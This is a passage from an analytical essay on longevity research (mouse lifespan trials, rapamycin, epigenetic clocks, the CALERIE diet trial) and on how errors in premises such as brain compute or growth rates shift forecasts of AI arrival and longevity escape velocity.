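- **Resveratrol.** In 2006 researchers found that it lengthened the lives of mice on a high-calorie diet. According to *The goal of geroscience is life extension*, it only prevented the early deaths that the diet caused, and three studies found no benefit in normal mice.
- **Metformin.** A 2013 study of this diabetes drug found a 5.8% gain in mean lifespan, as *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* recounts. The ITP could not reproduce it.
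- **Alpha-ketoglutarate.** The ITP gave it to mice from 18 months of age and then from 7 months, and neither worked. It also failed in a human trial, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow Aging in Mice* (2026).

Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent rejection of transplanted organs, is the main exception. In 2009 the ITP found that it lengthened the lives of both sexes even when treatment began at about 20 months, late in a mouse's life. A higher dose raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females, according to *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent*. At least twelve other groups have since studied its effect on mouse lifespan, and *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind.

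Rapamycin blocks mTOR, a protein that helps cells respond to nutrients, so de Grey's argument about famines might apply to it. But it affects metabolism differently from a restricted diet, and nobody knows whether its benefits shrink in long-lived species in the same way.

### Why short-lived control mice mislead

A percentage gain also depends on how long the untreated mice live. If they die early because of infections, stress or a poor diet, a drug can lengthen life by offsetting those problems without slowing ageing. Untreated mice can also die early by chance. If a strain normally has a median lifespan of 800 days but the control group's median is only 740, a useless drug will seem to lengthen life by 8% when the treated mice live the normal 800 days.

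An ITP trial of captopril, a blood-pressure drug, shows how much this can matter. The trial began with mice born in 2017, and *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The table shows the results for males.

| Laboratory | Median without captopril (days) | Median with captopril (days) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
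| Texas | 676 | 866 | +28% |
| Maine | 748 | 827 | +11% |
| Michigan | 790 | 744 | −6% |

The Texas controls were unusually short-lived even for that laboratory. Six of the 12 comparisons there involving drugs not previously known to lengthen life showed a significant benefit, compared with two in Maine and none in Michigan. The team suspects that something in the Texas laboratory harmed the untreated mice but not the treated ones. In the Texas results alone, captopril looked better than rapamycin.

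Pabis, Barardo and colleagues (2024) measured the problem across many studies in *The impact of short-lived controls on the interpretation of lifespan experiments*. In ITP data on 68 drugs, the lifespan gain tended to be larger where the controls died younger, with a correlation of −0.27. The team found almost the same pattern when they simulated experiments with no treatment by drawing both groups from the control mice, so chance could explain it. However, in an experiment that put 39 strains of mice on a low-calorie diet, the short-lived females benefited more than chance would predict. Strains that normally lived over 900 days did not benefit.

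Pabis and colleagues propose a "900-day rule", under which a result deserves confidence if the control mice had a median lifespan of about 900 days, give or take 50, or if the treated mice lived well beyond that. Of 30 groups of mice treated with rapamycin, 16 passed, compared with 1 of 20 treated with metformin. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and they accept that a drug that fails might still help the many people who live in poor conditions. De Grey's allies had already given a similar warning in SENS Research Foundation's *How (Not) to Run a Lifespan Study* (2011).

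Rapamycin combined with acarbose, a diabetes drug, produced the largest gain in the 2017 trial, raising median lifespan by 28% in females and 37% in males when treatment began at nine months. Compared with the ITP's usual medians of 883 and 800 days, the gains are still 25% and 23%. A 25% gain would add 20 years to the median for US men, but if people gained only as many days as the female mice, they would live about seven months longer. When treatment began at 16 months, the gains over the same controls were only 12% and 14%, so a forecast for people already middle-aged should start from these smaller figures.

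### What happened to the ten-year mouse forecast

De Grey expected to reach escape velocity by repairing damage, not with drugs like these. In 2004 he forecast that such repairs would triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. In July 2005 he complained in *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* (de Grey, 2005) that gerontologists were holding back funding by refusing to discuss such plans in public. That November, 28 researchers objected in *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) that nobody had shown that any of the proposed repairs lengthened the life of any organism. They included Richard Miller and David Harrison, who helped to run the ITP.

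By then the magazine Technology Review and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation had offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that his plan was too poor to deserve serious debate. According to Live Science, five teams entered and three met the terms. In July 2006 the judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, decided that nobody had won. Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy* reports that Venter wrote that the critics had not shown the plan to be unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters "have not made a compelling case for it". The magazine still paid its half of the prize to the geneticist Preston Estep and his colleagues for the best entry. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) objected that none of the judges had relevant expertise.

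The contest was only about whether the plan deserved debate, so passing it did not make the mouse forecast likely. The forecast's ten years ended in 2014 without the predicted result. De Grey can fairly say that he never had the $100 million a year that the forecast assumed. The failure therefore does not refute the forecast, but no successful result supports it.

His LEV Foundation has since tried to reach the goal by combining treatments. Its first trial began in 2023 with 1,000 mice aged about 18 months. It tested four treatments: a drug against senescent cells, a gene therapy that helps cells rebuild their chromosome ends, transplants of blood stem cells, and rapamycin. Some groups received one treatment, some three and some all four. The trial did not reach the foundation's target of adding at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan. That target was lower than the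 one in 2004, which required a mouse that would normally die at three to live two extra years.

This is evidence against an easy route to the goal, but weaker evidence against de Grey's theory, because the four treatments covered only some of his seven kinds of damage and rapamycin does not directly repair any of them. Each group also had only about 50 mice of each sex, roughly a third as many as the ITP uses, so the trial could easily miss small differences between combinations.

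### How a clock learns to estimate age

Lifespan trials are slow even in mice, which is why researchers want a clock that could replace them. Most clocks measure DNA methylation, small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags changes with age. To build a clock, researchers measure how many copies of the DNA carry a tag at each of thousands of sites, in samples from many people. A computer then selects the most informative sites and gives each a weight:

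score = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ... + wₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the share of DNA copies with a tag at the first site, and w₁ is its weight. The computer sets the weights so that the score matches a target as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights to keep the clock from memorising its training data.

What a clock's score means depends on what the clock was designed to predict. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses 353 sites and was designed to match people's ages. A perfect clock of this kind would be useless for testing treatments, because it would give everybody of the same age the same score, however healthy they were. Later designers chose targets related to health. PhenoAge predicts a combination of age and blood measurements linked to the risk of death, and GrimAge predicts the time until death, partly from traces that smoking leaves on DNA. DunedinPACE estimates how fast somebody is currently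 ageing. Its designers trained it on about 1,000 New Zealanders of the same age, using two decades of measurements of their hearts, lungs, kidneys and other organs.

Some of these scores predict death well, but lowering a score may not prevent death. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so scrubbing off the stain does not prevent the cancer. Similarly, a drug could change the tags on DNA without changing whatever kills people. Most clocks use blood, so a drug could also lower the score by changing the mixture of cells in a sample. Conversely, a treatment could prevent deaths in a way the tags do not reflect.

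The marketing of alpha-ketoglutarate shows the danger of relying on biological-age clocks. A company sold it with the claim that it lowered biological age by eight years, and Dr Stanfield's *The Anti-Aging Supplement Scam (New Evidence)* reports that the founder claimed to have personally reached longevity escape velocity. The evidence came from a clock with a four-year margin of error. Before trusting such a score, researchers would need trials of several treatments showing that larger falls in the score go with larger falls in deaths, and those trials would take as long as the ones the clock is supposed to replace.

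### What the CALERIE trial found

CALERIE is the best-known trial to have applied several biological-age clocks to people on a low-calorie diet. Researchers randomly assigned 220 healthy, non-obese adults to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. Most of the dieters cut their calories by only about 12%, according to Slashdot's *Cutting Calories May Slow Aging In Humans, Study Suggests*.

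The diet slowed ageing by 2% to 3% as measured by DunedinPACE, but did not significantly change PhenoAge or GrimAge. Daniel Belsky, who led the analysis and helped design DunedinPACE, concluded that it is possible to slow biological ageing in people. He may be right, because a measure of the current pace of ageing could detect a recent change before a measure of accumulated lifetime damage could. But DunedinPACE might instead be detecting ordinary benefits of weight loss, and the trial does not show which explanation is correct.

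It is also unclear how much longer the dieters should expect to live. Life Extension's *Calorie restriction reduced pace of aging in clinical trial* reports that the team compared the slower pace to a 10% to 15% lower risk of death. On the mortality curve for US men, that is like being 1.2 to 1.9 years younger. Yet someone who ages 2% to 3% more slowly for two years ends up only 15 to 22 days younger than they would have been. The larger figure comes from comparing people whose scores differ, perhaps because of decades of different habits. The smaller one assumes that the clock measures the actual rate of aging. The estimates differ about thirtyfold, and CALERIE was too short and too small to show which is closer to the truth.

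### Partial reprogramming in people

The problem with clocks is even worse when they are used to test partial cellular reprogramming. Scientists can turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on four genes, which also resets the tags on its DNA. In partial reprogramming, they switch on some of these genes, or all of them briefly, hoping to make the cell younger without losing its identity as a particular type of cell. A cell that loses its identity can form a tumour. Because the treatment rewrites the same tags that clocks measure, a lower score may show only that the tags have changed.

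Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025) write in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* that reprogramming has extended the remaining lifespan of old mice by more than 100%. In the experiment usually cited for this, treatment began when the mice were 124 weeks old. Untreated mice lived about nine more weeks and treated mice about 18, so total lifespan rose by only about 7%. Doubling the remaining life of very old mice is still striking if other laboratories can repeat it, but it does not imply that people would live twice as long.

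In January 2026 US regulators allowed the Boston company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of reprogramming, using a gene therapy for people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. Doctors inject three of the reprogramming genes into one eye, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The trial mainly measures safety but also tracks vision. Better vision would be important evidence that reprogramming can restore damaged human nerve cells, but we would learn almost nothing about lifespan from it, because the treatment is confined to the eye.

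A trial of lifespan itself would need a treatment for the whole body and many years. Suppose researchers compared 1,000 treated men aged 60 with 1,000 untreated men of the same age, and the treatment cut the risk of death by a fifth at every age. They would need about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 18 years at US male death rates. With 20,000 men, they could detect it in just over three years, but they would know only that fewer treated men had died in their early sixties. To measure the effect on median lifespan, they would have to wait until half of the treated men had died, which would take about 23 years if the treatment did nothing and longer if it worked.

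## How an error in a premise moves the date

A trial that settled how a treatment affects human lifespan would take decades, so forecasters will have to keep working with premises that may be wrong. How far an error moves the forecast date depends on how the calculation uses the premise. A tenfold error can move one forecast by a year and another by more than a decade. In forecasts of life extension, a much smaller error can change whether the event is predicted to happen at all.

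### The date formula

Suppose a forecast requires an amount R of something, the present level is C, and that level grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is

wait = ln(R / C) / ln(g)

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander describes Cotra's forecast as a matter of increasing training compute by twelve powers of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the requirement would be about 10^35 FLOP.

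| Yearly growth factor (g) | Extra wait if R is ten times higher | Wait for twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (what Cotra's inputs imply) | 2.5 years | 30.2 years |
| 3.6 (observed, training compute alone) | 1.8 years | 21.6 years |
| 10.7 (observed, effective compute) | 1.0 year | 11.7 years |

An error of a given factor in the requirement, R, shifts the date by the same number of years however long the wait is, while an error in the growth rate changes the wait in proportion. If capacity must grow by twelve powers of ten, a forecaster who assumes it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year when the true factor is 10.7 will predict a date ten years too late. With growth correctly set at 3.6, the forecaster would have to set R about 300,000 times too high to be ten years late.

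As the largest training runs get closer to the requirement, an error in the requirement changes the remaining wait by a larger proportion. At the observed growth rate, those runs should reach Cotra's medium-horizon median in a little over four years. If that median is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the wait is 2.4 years if the median is too high, or 6.3 years if it is too low.

The brain's computing rate also has a larger effect than the table suggests, because it enters Cotra's training formula twice. A higher rate increases both the computing the model does per second and its number of parameters, which the formula raises to the power 0.8. A tenfold error in the brain's rate therefore becomes a 63-fold error (10^1.8) in the training requirement. That moves the date by 4.5 years at the growth Cotra expected and 1.7 years at the observed growth. Replacing Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s with Dettmers's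 10^21 would add 27 years at the expected growth, or about 10 at the observed growth.

The medians for Cotra's short and long horizons are seven powers of ten apart, so Alexander overstates his case when he says the choice between horizons hardly matters on a scale of twelve powers of ten. Growth by seven powers of ten takes about 18 years at the rate she expected and 7 at the observed rate.

### When growth speeds up or slows down

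The formula assumes constant growth, but money and electricity are limited. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI progress would change if computing grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

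Their model assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so that progress in algorithms also depends on computing. In the long run,

growth rate of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental computing

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast too, and so does the time horizon. Most forecasts treat hardware and algorithms as separate inputs and would miss part of this delay. For the gap of 3 × 10^4 that remains to Cotra's medium-horizon median, halving the growth rate of computing alone would lengthen the wait from 4.3 years to about 6. If algorithms slowed down as well, it would be nearly 9.

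OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using these projections, Whitfill and colleagues found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability the delay was seven years, because more of the progress would have to come after the slowdown. They tested their forecasting model on two families of language models that differed in size but used the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat in the largest language models, and they do not consider the result decisive.

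By design, the model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more computing. If they can, growth will rise, as it does in Davidson's model, instead of falling, and the wait will be shorter than the formula gives. In either case, how far an error in R moves the date depends on the growth rate near the end of the wait, when developers have to make up the difference.

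An error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the date much further when hardware improves slowly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) required the cost of running a human-level system to fall below $25 an hour. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years, or about 36% a year. At that rate, each tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by seven and a half years. But if Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the gap had already closed when they wrote.

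Some errors can't be expressed as a change in R or g. Karnofsky points out on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI might be unable to learn some tasks even with enormous amounts of trial and error. In that case, no amount of computing would be enough for the method in Cotra's estimate.

### A missing process in an emulation

An error in a quantity moves the date further in forecasts of brain emulation than in forecasts of AI, because the technology improves more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues give two estimates of growth in recording capacity, a hundredfold since 2008 and fivefold per decade. A tenfold error in how much brain activity researchers have to record moves the date by 8.5 years at the faster rate and 14 years at the slower one.

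A missing process can be worse, because it adds a research task with its own timetable. Suppose a team expects to finish its wiring map and recordings in 2045, but discovers in 2040 that it also has to measure how every neuron responds to neuropeptides. If it takes 15 years to invent a method and 10 more to apply it to a whole brain, the emulation arrives in 2065. Faster microscopes for the wiring map would not bring that date forward. The formula can't be used to estimate the date either, because the present level of a measurement that nobody can make is zero.

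*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes between "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict, so mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a major problem.

Brain emulation now seems to need new ideas as well as sustained work. Sustained work can map more neurons, but nobody has shown how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, and the worm experiments suggest that some signals do not follow the wiring. Armstrong and Sotala therefore seem too generous in considering emulation one of the few routes to AI whose supporters had made a convincing case that it needs only sustained work. AI might find the missing ideas sooner, but a forecaster who relies on that makes the emulation date depend on an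 AI date.

### A threshold in the rate of ageing

Longevity escape velocity requires death rates to fall faster each year than ageing raises them. Published estimates of the rise with age include 8.5%, 9% and 10% a year. Suppose medicine starts cutting death rates by 9.5% a year and continues at that pace forever. The table shows what happens to men who are 60 when the cuts begin, if their risk of death that year is 0.95%.

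| Rise in death rates with each year of age | Share who live indefinitely |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 39% |
| 9% | 15% |
| 10% | None; half die within 62 years |

The three estimates differ by less than a fifth, which would hardly matter in a forecast of AI. Here they decide whether anybody escapes.

Errors about ageing matter this much because the example holds medical progress at 9.5%. If the rate of progress kept growing by 10% a year, it would pass 8.5% and reach 10% less than two years later, so an error about ageing would move the date only slightly. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast ageing raises the risk of death and whether medical progress will level off before it reaches that rate. Recent progress has been far slower than that, so there is little evidence on the second question.

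### When the requirement and the growth rate are both uncertain

A forecaster who is unsure of both R and g can try many combinations, as Sandberg did for brain emulation. The simulation below is small enough to do by hand and combines three equally likely gaps with three equally likely growth factors. Each cell shows the wait in years.

| Gap to close | g = 2.5 | g = 3.6 | g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
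| 9 powers of ten | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| 12 powers of ten | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| 15 powers of ten | 38 | 27 | 15 |

Using only the middle values gives 22 years, which is also the median of the nine results, but it leaves out the spread. If the two inputs are independent, there is a two in nine chance that the wait is 12 years or less, and the same chance that it is 30 or more.

A forecaster who varies only the gap and fixes growth at 2.5 gets waits of 23, 30 and 38 years, and so would still see no chance of a wait under 20 years. In the full table, that chance is four in nine. Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for fixing its growth rates in this way. In his own short-timeline scenario, there was about a 15% chance that training a transformative system would be possible before 2025, with roughly ten times more computing and some engineering. Developers have since used much more computing than that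 without producing such a system, though a single 15% forecast that didn't come true is weak evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

The inputs may also be linked. If a larger gap always comes with slower growth, only the 9-, 22- and 38-year cells are possible, and the chance of each extreme rises from one in nine to one in three. Cotra's reasoning supports this link, since she expected algorithms to improve more slowly on a harder problem, but later research found faster progress on hard tasks. If a larger gap always comes with faster growth, the waits are 15, 22 and 23 years, and the forecast is much more certain than it looked. The median is 22 years whether the inputs are independent or linked in either direction, so readers can't tell from the median which assumption the forecaster made.

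Single values can mislead even more when many factors are uncertain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* with a simplified calculation of whether other civilisations exist. They multiply nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2, to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. When they draw the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

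### Why more anchors may not help

Averaging several estimates reduces error only as far as the estimates make different mistakes. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose six anchors are each typically wrong by three powers of ten. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 1.2 powers of ten. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 2.3 powers of ten, and adding more such anchors would not reduce that below 2.1.

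The brain's computing rate affects five of Cotra's six anchors (the lifetime anchor, the genome anchor and all three versions of the neural-network anchor), which together have 80% of the weight. All six use the same growth rates. Even if the high and low anchors cancelled out, as Alexander argues, averaging them could not have corrected the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, because that error was the same for every anchor.

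The same caution applies to agreement between forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, which they regard as stronger evidence than any one method could give. But people who answer surveys or trade on prediction markets can read the computing models, and they all see the same new AI systems, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were independent. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the methods share significant limitations and that nobody has independently validated the influential models.

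### How one premise spreads through several forecasts

Carlsmith's estimate is now used in work on other subjects. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a benchmark for the human brain when estimating how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and personalities will exist. One of Shiller's methods divides the computing available for such systems by the amount each one needs. A tenfold error in that amount changes the estimated number of systems tenfold, whereas in a forecast of AI's arrival it might move the date by only a year or two.

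Shiller also uses a small language model, Llama-2 7B, as a benchmark, which limits the effect of an error about the brain. His main estimates from computing supply use that model, so such an error would not change them. One of these estimates is about 44 million digital minds in 2030 if they get 0.01% of the computing. He makes a separate estimate from how many people are likely to want such systems.

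Sharma uses 10^16 FLOP/s to express the world's computing power in "brain-equivalents", and explains that this is a rough unit, not a claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Carlsmith was similarly careful, but other writers can easily drop such qualifications when they need a single number to divide by. Several later works use 10^15, but their repeated use of the figure doesn't count as separate evidence for it.

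Forecasts of longer lives now use AI forecasts as premises. In a June 2026 interview reported by The News International, Kurzweil said that trials on "simulated humans" would be happening by 2030 and that people would get back at least a year of life per year by 2032. The two dates are two years apart, so if the simulations arrive in 2040, his reasoning puts that gain in life in 2042 at the earliest. Amodei places a doubled lifespan five to ten years after powerful AI. That means 2045 to 2050 if AI arrives in 2040, Cotra's median in 2022, and 2057 to 2062 if it arrives in 2052, her original median.

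A 12-year delay in a technology matters a great deal to the people who hope to benefit from it. On the mortality curve for US men, a man aged 70 in 2026 has a 74% chance of living until 2035 but only a 27% chance of living until 2047.

An error about the brain can therefore shift the date forecast for AI and, with it, the date forecast for longer lifespans. At the observed growth rate, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would move both dates by less than two years. The claim that faster research can slow or repair ageing matters much more, because if it is false, early AI will not lengthen lives. Kurzweil and Amodei both assume this claim and the early arrival of AI, so their agreement is not independent support for either premise.

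### Multiplying a chain of conditions

If an event needs several things to happen, its probability is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Condition | Probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
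| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |
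| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low result. Ten conditions with a 58% chance each would give about the same product as their estimates, and ten with an 80% chance each would give 11%.

The brain figure affects two of the conditions, because a machine that needs less computing is cheaper to run and needs fewer chips and power stations. If a lower figure raised the third condition to 80% and the fifth to 90%, the total would be about 4%, ten times higher. That is still a small chance, so the paper's conclusion depends on both the biology and a demanding definition, which requires robots and large-scale use as well as a capable system.

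The following example illustrates several ways that multiplying probabilities can go wrong. Suppose that reaching longevity escape velocity by 2050 requires powerful AI by 2035, much faster biology as a result, treatments that cut death rates faster than ageing raises them, and approval and distribution in time. For illustration, suppose also that each has a 60% chance regardless of the others. The chance of all four is then 13%.

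Now suppose the conditions share a cause. There is a 50% chance that technical problems are generally easier than they look, which would give each condition a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that they are harder, which would give each a 30% chance. Each condition still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance of all four is 33%. If the first three come true, the problems are probably the easier kind, so a calculation that assumes those successes should give the fourth an 88% chance instead of 60%.

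The chain also leaves out other routes. If powerful AI does not arrive by 2035, ordinary research might still produce the treatments, and a 10% chance of that adds four percentage points to the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both mistakes by using broad conditions and by adjusting each probability for the ones before it. For example, they thought progress towards powerful AI would make war and regulation more likely.

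A chain can also make an event look too likely by leaving out a step the event requires. If the treatments must also pass a long human trial, another independent step with a 60% chance of success, the 13% falls to 8%. Forecasts of brain emulation are especially prone to this error because nobody knows how many processes a model has to include.

### Whether forecasters choose dates that suit them

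With so many uncertain inputs, a forecaster could reach a convenient date using only defensible numbers. Carlsmith's main range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four powers of ten. In Cotra's formula, moving from one end to the other changes the date by 18 years at the growth rate she expected and by 7 years at the observed rate.

Some suspect that people predict the technologies they want will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. They found that 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is close to what chance could produce, since if the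 differences between the two dates were spread evenly over 50 years, a ten-year window would contain 20% of them.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the same data. If everybody predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, older people would predict much shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

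These tests may have looked at the wrong technology. Human-level AI would not necessarily save anyone's life, so AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for mind uploading. Maes reportedly compared public predictions of uploading with the years in which the forecasters would turn 70, and found that the dates matched for each of them. According to Kelly, however, nobody kept the data.

The best-known forecasts of escape velocity fit the law. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and de Grey in 1963. On the mortality curve for US men, half the men of Kurzweil's age will have died by about 2036, and half of those of de Grey's age by about 2047. Their forecast dates, 2032 and 2040, are four and seven years earlier. But two famous cases are not a fair sample, and both men give reasons for their dates that can be judged separately from their motives. A proper test would collect many forecasts of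 uploading and life extension, including those of people who expect to die before the dates they predict.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that AI always seems to be about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions they examined, 34 put it 16 to 25 years in the future. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. The mistake does not affect the lifetime test, which did not separate experts from others.

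When Grace and Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Wishful thinking could explain this difference, but so could selection, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book on the subject, describes selection as a worse problem than the supposed habit of predicting great changes within one's own lifetime. Selection would make published dates too early on average even if every forecaster were honest.
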